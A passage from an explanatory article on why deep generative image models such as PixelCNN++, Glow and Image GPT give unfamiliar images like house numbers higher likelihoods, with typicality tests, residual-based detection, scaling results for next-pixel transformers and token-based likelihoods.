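| Unseen CIFAR-10 | 94.7 | 92.5 | 92.3 |
| SVHN | 100 | 90.9 | 37.3 |
| All black | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| All white | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| GAN samples | 0 | 0 | 69.7 |
| Random noise | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |

The lower limit rejects the black and white images but only 9.1% of the house numbers, not much more than the 7.5% of genuine CIFAR-10 photographs that the two limits together reject. The rule makes the opposite error on the GAN samples, rejecting every one even though they resemble the training images.

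House numbers pass because the code lengths of photographs vary so much. If an average house number, at 2.1 bits per dimension, lies within two standard deviations of about 2.9, then one standard deviation is at least roughly 0.4 bits per dimension, or some 1,200 bits per image. If each of the 3,072 values instead contributed an independent random number of bits with a standard deviation of 2, the total would vary by only about 111 bits, because high and low contributions would mostly cancel. The rule would then reject all house numbers, since they would lie more than 20 standard deviations from the average.

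This cancelling, which mathematicians call concentration, makes the coin's typical set useful, but it depends on adding up many roughly independent contributions. Suppose someone instead chooses at random between the 90% coin and a fair one, then tosses it 100 times. Sequences from the biased coin take around 48 bits to encode, and those from the fair coin about 101. The average, which is the entropy, is about 74 bits, but hardly any sequence takes that many, so a narrow band around the entropy would exclude nearly everything the source produces. Photographs resemble this second source, because whether a picture shows open sky or gravel affects thousands of pixels at once.

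### Log-probabilities that do not concentrate

Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) measured the spread directly in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*. Their model is related to diffusion models and outputs an image's log-density in a single step. They trained it on ImageNet photographs at 64 by 64 pixels and scored the 50,000 test images in greyscale.

The log-densities span 34.4 decibels per dimension, or about 11.4 bits. Over 4,096 pixels, the most probable photograph has a density about 10¹⁴⁰⁰⁰ times that of the least probable. The span can exceed the 8 bits of an uncompressed pixel because densities have no upper limit. It depends only on the two most extreme images, so it exaggerates the usual differences. Guth and colleagues also found that the distribution closely follows a Gumbel curve, a lopsided bell with a long tail, here toward high probability. If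 50,000 draws from such a curve have this span, their standard deviation is roughly one bit per dimension, or about 4,000 bits per image. That is even wider than the spread that Dalal's figures suggest for PixelCNN++.

As usual, pictures of small objects on blank, often white backgrounds have the highest densities, and heavily textured pictures have the lowest. A uniform mid-grey image had a higher density than all the example photographs in the paper. Changing a photograph's brightness had little effect on its density, while raising its contrast lowered it.

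Training accidents are an unlikely cause, because two models trained on separate sets of 100,000 photographs assigned almost the same values to the same images. Guth's team acknowledges that both models could share a bias, and there is no proof that the training method yields accurate densities. However, the average score is comparable to those of the best models of the time.

The arithmetic from the coin example still holds. The frequency of images with a given density equals that density multiplied by the volume of all images that have it. Since photographs occur across the entire range of densities, the volumes must shrink almost as fast as the densities grow. But the assumption that nearly all photographs share one density fails. Averages over large batches still converge, so Nalisnick and colleagues' test remains justified for large batches. For single images, a density range wide enough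 to include most familiar photographs, from plain skies to gravel, will also include many unfamiliar ones.

### Testing the prediction errors

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, had already pointed out that no known theorem guarantees concentration for distributions as irregular as natural images. Their proposal keeps the idea of typicality but applies it to the errors in the model's predictions. For the pixel value at position t, the residual is

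Rₜ = (xₜ − E[xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁]) / σₜ

The expectation is the model's average prediction from the earlier pixels, and σₜ is the usual size of the error at that position. If the predictions are right on average, the error at one pixel doesn't help predict whether the next prediction will be too high or too low. Residuals of familiar images should therefore be uncorrelated, like white noise. In a foreign image, the model may repeat a mistake, such as underestimating the brightness of a stroke in one row and again in the same column of the next.

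To measure this, Wang and colleagues use a statistic from the analysis of time series, the Box–Pierce statistic:

Q = d Σₗ ρₗ²

Here d is the number of pixel values and ρₗ is the correlation between residuals l places apart in the sequence. In a colour image 32 pixels wide, values one row apart are 96 places apart. The team included only distances l that are multiples of 96, so that Q responds to vertical patterns. A high Q marks an image as foreign. The score requires accurate average predictions but not accurate probabilities, so it is less sensitive to the width of the predicted curves.

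It can also detect patterns that leave the sum of squared residuals unchanged. For example, if the residuals alternate between two values and have the right average size, a test based on that sum would detect nothing wrong, even though residuals two places apart would be perfectly correlated.

The AUROCs below are for single images scored with PixelCNN++. The two-sided score measures how far an image's likelihood lies from the median for familiar images, in either direction. The compressor ratio is the complexity correction proposed by Serrà and colleagues.

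| Training images | Foreign images | Likelihood | Two-sided | Compressor ratio | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.15 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.85 |

The two-sided score only partly corrects the reversals, and it does worse than plain likelihood against CelebA faces. The residual test is more dependable but not always best. When PixelSNAIL, a later autoregressive model, was trained on Tiny ImageNet, the residual test reached only 0.62 against house numbers, while the two-sided score reached 0.93.

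Wang's team also replaced the neural network with a single multivariate Gaussian, which can represent only linear relations between pixels. Its likelihoods ranked house numbers above CIFAR-10 photographs even more consistently, with an AUROC of 0.02, so it is hard to blame the reversal on the peculiarities of deep networks. The residual test based on the Gaussian reached an AUROC of 0.95. This suggests that the benchmark is easy, because linear correlations between pixels are enough to tell the two collections apart.

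The test lost most of its power when the team made the collections more alike in texture. They kept CIFAR-10 as the familiar source and took the unfamiliar images from the CIFAR-100 classes that contain no vehicles and no animals except insects. With PixelCNN++, the residual test scored 0.58 and plain likelihood 0.49. Residuals from a variational autoencoder scored up to 0.84. A PixelCNN++ trained only on animals and vehicles can therefore make ordinary prediction errors on an image of a chair or a cup.

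Another experiment examined whether the high likelihoods of outliers are mistakes. The team treated a variational autoencoder as the true source so that they could estimate the true densities, and trained a PixelCNN++ on 80,000 of its samples. They created outliers by setting half of the numbers in the autoencoder's random code to zero, their most probable value. This is like fixing half of the coin tosses at heads. The outliers had higher densities under the true source, so the higher likelihoods that PixelCNN++ gave them were not mistakes in this case.

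### Choosing other coordinates

An image's density depends on the coordinates used to describe it, and Le Lan and Dinh show that the typical set does too. They argue that a detector with unlimited data should give the same result for an image under any lossless encoding. Detectors based on density or typicality don't meet this standard.

Their simplest construction uses the same step-by-step predictions as an autoregressive model. It goes through the pixels in order and replaces each value with its percentile in the distribution predicted from the earlier pixels. A value higher than 30% of the predicted possibilities becomes 0.3. For continuous pixel values, this replacement is exactly reversible, so it loses no information. But if the predictions are perfect, the new numbers are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so every transformed image has a density of exactly 1 and density can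 no longer rank images. The typicality test also accepts every image, because every image's log-density equals the average.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that, in two or more dimensions, for any two points, some reversible change of coordinates swaps their densities and leaves the overall distribution the same. Even knowing in advance that the data follow a standard Gaussian is therefore not enough to decide which of two images is the outlier.

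Le Lan and Dinh concede that the formal argument does not carry over to discrete pixel values such as those of PixelCNN++, but point out that someone still has to decide which values count as different. Their example is an image of 15,625 pixels. Nearly all of them take one of 1,000 almost identical shades close to black, about one in 1,000 is white, and about one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. A viewer picks out the white pixels as unusual, but white is exactly as probable as each near-black shade, so a test based on probability flags only the dark grey. White stands out if one first merges the dark shades into a single category. As with the coin, the result depends on whether one counts individual outcomes or groups of them.

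This freedom makes little practical difference for the black image. Dropping the last binary digit of every pixel value would merge the brightness levels in pairs and save at most 3,072 bits on an average photograph. The photograph would still take about 5,900 bits, while the black image would take no more than its present 25. The choice matters more for close comparisons, such as the one between CIFAR-10 and CelebA.

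Le Lan and Dinh also answer the objection that a perfect model would give house numbers a density of zero in any coordinates, noting that even the slightest Gaussian noise in the training source makes every density positive. This is true, but the densities could still be tiny. If every pixel value in a house-number image differed by ten brightness levels from the nearest possible CIFAR-10 image, and the noise had a standard deviation of one level, this difference would lower the log-density by over 200,000 bits. The disagreement therefore depends on whether the source of CIFAR-10 could produce anything close to a house number.

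A ratio of two densities does not depend on the choice of coordinates, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor. Le Lan and Dinh consider such ratios more promising for this reason, and they include the noise-based and compressor-based ratios among them. Using a ratio still requires an assumption about what the outliers look like.

### Typical in which respect

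Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object that typicality requires a similar choice. If images have 3,072 pixel values drawn from independent standard Gaussians, with 0 as mid-grey, nearly all of them lie at a distance of about √3072, or 55, from the uniform grey image. The grey image itself, at distance 0, has the highest density but is extremely atypical by this measure. It is perfectly typical in average brightness, which is very close to 0 for nearly all samples.

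The density of this Gaussian depends only on an image's distance from mid-grey, so that distance alone determines whether the image is in the typical set. An image in which every pixel equals 1, a uniform light grey, is exactly √3072 from mid-grey. Its log-density therefore equals the average, which puts it in the middle of the typical set even though it has no content. Yet it looks nothing like the static that this source produces, and its average brightness is 55 standard deviations from the expected value.

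Li and colleagues trace the trouble to the question that likelihood answers. A detector should estimate whether an image comes from the foreign source, and Bayes' rule gives the odds of that as

odds(foreign | x) = [p(x | foreign) / p(x | familiar)] × prior odds

A model of the familiar images supplies only the denominator of the likelihood ratio. Suppose familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The perfect model of the familiar values peaks at 0, so it gives −2 the same low likelihood as 2, although −2 is almost certainly familiar. Its AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model that peaks far to the left, so that likelihood falls as the value rises, reaches 0.92, the best possible.

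Something similar happened with real images. Among RealNVP flows of different sizes trained on CelebA, those that fitted faces better were, past a certain point, worse at detecting CIFAR-10 photographs. A better density model is therefore not necessarily a better detector, though this example does not show that it is usually a worse one.

The same formula shows when a very high likelihood should count as suspicious. Suppose 100 tosses all land heads, but the biased coin may have been swapped for another. If the other coin lands heads 99% of the time, the result is about 14,000 times as probable under the swap, which is strong evidence for it. If the other coin is fair, the same result is overwhelming evidence against a swap, even though the sequence is just as far outside the original coin's typical set.

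The obvious alternative source for a black image is a broken camera. If one image in 10,000 comes from a camera that produces only black frames, and the rest come from a source that produces a black frame once in 25 million images, the odds that a given black image came from the broken camera are about 2,500 to 1. For an image of a house number, the alternative is a source of images with plain surfaces and clear edges. We can't tell how common such a source is from the image's likelihood under a model of animals and vehicles.

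## Next-pixel transformers at larger scale

PixelCNN and PixelCNN++ are small by current standards, and most of the experiments trained them on about 50,000 thumbnails. A larger network with more data might learn more about how the parts of a picture fit together and then rank images differently. This depends partly on how much the training objective rewards such learning.

### What incoherence costs

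The mixture that Theis and colleagues imagined generates pure noise 99% of the time, yet it needs at most 6.6 more bits to encode an image than the good model it contains. That is less than 0.1% of what PixelCNN++ needs for a CIFAR-10 photograph, or 0.002 bits per dimension, a difference that is lost when researchers round their scores to two decimals.

The penalty is so small because the mixture selects between noise and the good model only once per image. When it predicts a real photograph pixel by pixel, noise has 99% of the weight at the first pixel. But the first few pixels are usually too alike to be noise, so the weight shifts to the good model, which makes nearly all the remaining predictions. When the mixture generates an image, it usually starts with noisy pixels, and the same updating keeps the weight on noise for the rest of the image.

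Replacing the pure noise with stored training photographs, each with imperceptible noise added, makes 99% of the samples look real, and the mixture still loses at most 6.6 bits. Similarly, the GAN samples looked real but had poor likelihoods under PixelCNN++.

Trained networks fail less abruptly than this mixture, and the objective rewards some long-range structure. Distant context lowered one PixelCNN's loss by about 400 bits per photograph, 60 times the mixture's penalty but only about 4% of the total. A network with limited capacity may therefore reduce its loss more by improving textures than by improving shapes.

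### Separating layout from texture

One early remedy was to model the layout separately. Kolesnikov and Lampert (2016), in *PixelCNN Models with Auxiliary Variables for Natural Image Modeling*, trained one network to generate a greyscale copy of a CIFAR-10 image with 16 brightness levels, and another to generate the full-colour image from that copy. An image determines its greyscale copy, so the bits needed to encode the copy and then the image given the copy add up to roughly the bits needed to encode the image directly.

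The copy took 0.459 bits per dimension, or about 1,410 bits per image, and the remaining colour and texture took 2.52, or about 7,740 bits per image. The total of 2.98 bits per dimension was slightly worse than PixelCNN++'s 2.92, but the samples often showed recognisable cars, dogs and horses. Even the copy's 1,410 bits encode many edges and shadows that have little to do with the overall layout.

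Kolesnikov and Lampert checked whether the second network was the weak point by using it to colour greyscale copies of real photographs. The results looked about as plausible as the originals. The weakness of earlier PixelCNNs therefore seems to be mostly in modelling the greyscale image, which accounts for 15% of the bits. But the method uses three networks, including one that processes the greyscale copy, while PixelCNN++ uses one, so extra capacity may explain some of the improvement.

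They also built 128 by 128 pixel faces up from 8 by 8 pixel thumbnails. A thumbnail already sets the rough position of the face and hair, and it took about 880 bits, around 1% of the total for a full-size face.

Chen, Kingma and colleagues (2016), in *Variational Lossy Autoencoder*, put the layout into a code instead. When a variational autoencoder has a powerful autoregressive decoder, training often leaves its code empty. They explained this by counting bits. Even with a perfect decoder, the average cost of an image is

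average cost = H(data) + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))

The first term is the entropy of the images. The second is the number of extra bits needed because the encoder q only approximates the correct distribution of codes. A decoder that receives all earlier pixels can predict the image without the code, and an empty code avoids these extra bits. The group therefore restricted the decoder to a small window of neighbouring pixels, so that the code has to describe the larger shapes.

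A later model, *JetFormer* (2024), is trained to maximize the likelihood of raw pixels, but with noise added to the images, most heavily early in training. The noise hides fine texture, so the model has to learn the larger shapes first. This significantly improved the images it generated.

### Image GPT

In *Generative Pretraining from Pixels*, Chen, Radford and colleagues (2020) kept the plain next-pixel objective and enlarged the network. Their Image GPT is a transformer with almost the same design as OpenAI's language model GPT-2. Each prediction can draw directly on any earlier pixel, with no built-in preference for neighbours. To shorten the sequence, they reduced the images to a palette of 512 colours, so a 32 by 32 pixel image takes 1,024 predictions instead of 3,072.

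"Generative Pretraining from Pixels" trained next-pixel transformers on ImageNet photographs without labels, then tested what they had learned with a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the activations of one layer while the network stays frozen. Accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes was 41.9% with 76 million parameters, 54.5% with 455 million and 60.3% with 1.4 billion, compared with 0.1% for guessing. On CIFAR-10, the largest model reached 96.3%, higher than a conventional network trained with labels.

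The best features came from the middle of the network. Chen and colleagues suggest that the first layers gather information from across the image and the later ones use it to predict the next pixel. Accuracy rose as the loss on unseen images fell, but larger models had better features at the same loss. Two networks with equal likelihoods can therefore differ in how much they have learned about content.

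Recognition can also improve when the loss has almost stopped falling. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) splits the loss into a constant that no model can remove and a reducible part that shrinks as compute grows. On images of 8 by 8 pixels, models with nearly a billion parameters brought the reducible part down to a few nats per image. Accuracy after further training on labels kept rising smoothly as this loss approached the constant. This is plausible because naming an ImageNet class takes only about 10 bits.

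However, a linear probe gives only indirect evidence of global structure. Image GPT's features are averages over all positions in the image, and local textures such as fur or grass reveal a lot about the class. Asking a model to complete a picture more directly tests whether it can arrange the parts correctly.

### The best size depends on the goal

*Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026; first released November 2025) used both tests to study how next-pixel prediction improves with scale. The Google DeepMind team trained transformers on JFT-300M, a Google collection of about 300 million varied images. At 32 by 32 pixels, one pass through it covers over 300 billion pixels.

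They started from five networks with 10 million to 449 million parameters and made six variants of each by halving or doubling its depth, its width or both. The variants of a network all had the same compute budget, so larger ones trained on fewer pixels. At 32 by 32 pixels, the budgets ran from 1.6 × 10¹⁸ to 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs (arithmetic operations). For each budget, the team fitted a curve to performance against model size to find the best size, then compared budgets to see how that size grows with compute. Doing this at 16, 32 and 64 pixels per side took 105 training runs.

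They measured performance in three ways:

- The next-pixel loss, or average negative log-likelihood.
- Accuracy on ImageNet with a linear probe.
- The quality of completed images. The model received the top half of a photograph and generated the bottom half pixel by pixel. The Fréchet distance then compared the completed images with real ones, using features from DINOv2, a network for general image recognition. Lower is better.

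If C is the compute budget, the best model size grows as C to the power a, and the best number of training pixels as C to the power b. The main study at 32 by 32 gave these values:

| Measure | a (model size) | b (training pixels) | Growth with 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-pixel loss | 0.55 | 0.45 | 12.6 times the parameters, 7.9 times the pixels |
| Classification | 0.56 | 0.44 | 13.2 times the parameters, 7.6 times the pixels |
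| Completion | 0.49 | 0.51 | 9.5 times the parameters, 10.5 times the pixels |

As compute grows, choosing the model size with the lowest loss therefore produces a network that is too large, and trained on too few images, to complete pictures as well as the available compute allows. Yan and colleagues suggest that generation needs more varied data because it involves everything from object types to rare textures.

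The difference between 0.55 and 0.56 means little. A second set of fits at the same resolution, which included the smallest network, gave exponents of 0.53 for classification and 0.48 for completion. But completion had the lower exponent at all three resolutions, so the direction of that difference is more reliable than its size.

The team tested the fits by training two larger models at 3.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, five times the highest budget in the main study. One was trained with the best recipe for classification and reached 46.41%, against a prediction of 46.39%. The other was trained with the recipe for completion and reached a Fréchet distance of 240, against a prediction of 244.

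These results count against the idea that next-pixel training can teach only local texture. But a good score on the completion test doesn't guarantee that a model can produce a coherent picture from nothing. Theis and colleagues' mixture of a good model and noise would score well, because the top half of a real CIFAR-10 photograph takes about 7,800 fewer bits under the good model than under noise, which shifts all the weight to the good model before completion starts.

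### Why pixels are expensive to learn from

Yan and colleagues found that image models trained on pixels need 10 to 20 times as many tokens per parameter as language models, counting each pixel as one token. The best ratio was over 400, compared with about 20 for text. By the common rule of thumb that training takes six operations per parameter per token, 3.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs at a ratio of 400 would train a model of about 380 million parameters on 150 billion pixels. At a ratio of 20, the same compute would train a language model about 4.5 times as large on 34 billion tokens. Yan and colleagues attribute the difference to how little a single pixel reveals about content, since the same value could belong to a cat, a car or the sky.

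Learning recognition through next-pixel prediction also takes a lot of compute. The paper cites two established methods, MAE and DINO, which reach accuracy comparable to 80% on ImageNet with 4.6 × 10²⁰ and 2.1 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. MAE trains a model to fill in missing patches of an image, and DINO trains one to produce matching features for different crops of the same image. Next-pixel prediction reached 46.41% with a similar amount of compute, but it used images of only 32 by 32 pixels, so the objective may not account for the whole gap.

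The training images matter too. The 455-million-parameter Image GPT used about 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs by the same rule of thumb, and it reached 54.5%, eight points more than Yan's model. It had trained on ImageNet photographs, which probably helped it on the ImageNet test.

Increasing the resolution from 16 to 32 pixels per side clearly improved classification, but increasing it further to 64 helped only slightly. Completion kept improving up to 64. A 32-pixel thumbnail thus already contains most of what identifies an object, but it lacks realistic detail.

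### The projection to 10²⁴ operations

Everything above 3.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs is extrapolation. Yan and colleagues extended their fits to 10²⁴, about 2,900 times the compute of their largest test runs:

| Resolution | Predicted accuracy | Predicted Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 54.4% | 812.6 |
| 32 × 32 | 79.0% | 326.7 |
| 64 × 64 | 84.9% | 92.9 |

The distances here are between completed images and photographs at their original resolution, so they are not comparable with the measured distance of 240, for which the real images were also 32 by 32 pixels.

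Even at the same resolution, the best model for classification differs from the best one for completion. At 32 by 32, the best classification model would have about 40 billion parameters and train on 4.1 billion images, while the best completion model would have 10 billion parameters and train on 16.4 billion images. According to the paper's abstract, data must grow three to five times faster for generation. The exponents are much closer than that, so the factor seems to refer to the amount of data needed rather than its growth rate. In this example, completion needs four times as much data.

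The projected accuracies rise by a constant amount for every tenfold increase in compute, about 11 points at 64 by 64. At that rate, accuracy at 64 by 64 would pass 100% at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, so the gains must slow before then. The projected distance would fall below 49.6 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. Real photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 are already that far from the originals, so this trend can't continue for long either. The successful predictions at 3.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs covered a fivefold increase in compute, which is little evidence of where either trend will slow.

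Yan and colleagues expect pixel-by-pixel modelling to become feasible within five years, and they see compute rather than data as the main obstacle. They base this forecast on the compute used for leading AI models growing four- to fivefold each year.

### Whether simple images still rank highest

Yan's experiments do not compare the likelihoods of familiar and unfamiliar images, so a larger model could recognise objects better and still give its highest likelihoods to plain backgrounds. Lu and colleagues ran the closest recent test, a 2026 study of rankings within CIFAR-10 that included Image GPT.

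Image GPT also ranked simple photographs highest. Its ranking correlated at 0.73 with simplicity measured by JPEG file length, compared with 0.90 for PixelCNN++. When simplicity was measured by brightness differences between neighbouring pixels, the correlation was 0.73 for Image GPT and 0.55 for PixelCNN++. Neither model had this preference before training.

A transformer trained on a single complex photograph also came to favour simple images. At two points in training, its rankings had correlations of 0.96 and 0.94 with those of the model trained on all of CIFAR-10. Convolutions are therefore not necessary for the effect. For PixelCNN++, the correlation was only 0.13, and it isn't clear why training on one complex photograph produces the preference in a transformer but not in PixelCNN++.

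Lu and colleagues did not vary the size of Image GPT, and they show the comparison with house numbers only for Glow. How scale affects that reversal in pixel transformers has not been tested.

Scale alone may not remove the preference for simple images. PixelCNN++ needs about 2,500 fewer bits for a house number than for a CIFAR-10 photograph. No model can encode photographs in fewer bits on average than their entropy. If that entropy is above the 2.1 bits per dimension that house numbers now need, better predictions of photographs alone can't reverse the ranking. House numbers would also have to require more bits, which could happen if a larger model learned patterns so specific to animals and vehicles that its predictions on other images got worse.

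Broader training data would complicate the test. JFT-300M includes many images that contain text, and a model trained on it may well have seen house numbers. If it has, assigning them a high likelihood would not be a mistake, because they would not be a new kind of image.

### When the model predicts tokens instead of pixels

Many autoregressive generators avoid long pixel sequences by using a tokenizer. *Autoregressive Models in Vision* (2024) describes this approach in two stages. First, an encoder turns the image into a small grid of feature vectors and replaces each vector with an entry from a learned list, the codebook. Then a transformer learns to predict each entry's index number, one after another. To produce a picture, a decoder turns the grid generated by the transformer back into pixels.

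The likelihood formula looks the same as before but measures something else. In *Vector-quantized Image Modeling with Improved VQGAN* (2021), P(x) is a product over codebook entries instead of pixel values. If the encoder always gives the same image x the same codes c, the relation to pixel likelihood is

log p(x) = log P(c) + log p(x | c)

A token model gives only P(c), the total probability of all images that share these codes, and not p(x | c), the probability of this particular image among them.

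The missing term contains most of the bits. *Ada-TokenCom* (2026) gives an average of 11.42 bits per token for a small version of LlamaGen, a token-based generator. At that rate, a 16 by 16 grid of tokens takes about 2,900 bits, or 0.015 bits per pixel value for a photograph of 256 by 256 pixels. The best of Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh's lossless compressors needed 3.24 bits per pixel value on ImageNet.

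The information missing from the codes depends on how the tokenizer is trained. The autoencoder in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) uses two objectives. One compares the features that another network extracts from the original and reconstructed images, and the other rewards patches that a discriminator network classifies as real. Neither requires exact pixel values, so the faint noise that reversed Glow's ranking of house numbers and photographs might hardly change the codes.

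The choice of tokenizer also changes the score. *When Worse is Better* (2024) describes a trade-off in which codes with fewer bits make reconstructions less accurate but leave the transformer less to predict. In the extreme case, a tokenizer that gave every image the same codes would reduce the transformer's loss to zero. The paper's tokenizer reconstructs images less accurately than a standard one given equal training compute, but it leads to better generated images. Scores from models with different tokenizers are therefore not comparable. *Ada-TokenCom* lists 8.09 bits per token for Taming Transformers, which doesn't show that this earlier generator, with its own tokenizer, models images better than LlamaGen.

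Predicting tokens instead of pixels does not by itself make content easier to learn. Image GPT reached 65.2% accuracy on ImageNet when it predicted images of 48 by 48 pixels. When Chen and colleagues replaced the pixels with a 48-by-48 grid of tokens from larger images, the best layer reached 65.3%.

Plain areas often remain easy to predict, but this can depend on the text prompt. *Towards Better & Faster Autoregressive Image Generation* (2025) reports that token predictions are more certain in areas of solid colour than in complex objects. In *Group Critical-token Policy Optimization for Autoregressive Image Generation* (2025), the background was less predictable than the subject with short prompts and more predictable with detailed ones. A short prompt may name a dog without saying where it is, which leaves many backgrounds possible. Both papers measured uncertainty while a model was generating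 its own images, not while it was scoring unfamiliar ones.

A tokenizer could make unfamiliar images harder to detect. It has to assign codes to every image, including kinds it never trained on, and may give an unfamiliar texture the codes of a familiar one. The transformer can't recover the difference. *Transformer-based out-of-distribution detection for clinically safe segmentation* (2022) applies token likelihoods to three-dimensional medical scans and maps each token's likelihood back to its place in the scan. Such a map can reveal a small group of improbable tokens that would hardly affect the scan's total likelihood.

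Features from pretrained encoders may be a better basis for likelihoods than a tokenizer's output, which has to keep enough information to rebuild the picture, including its background. Likelihoods computed from encoder features matched the best out-of-distribution detection methods in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*.
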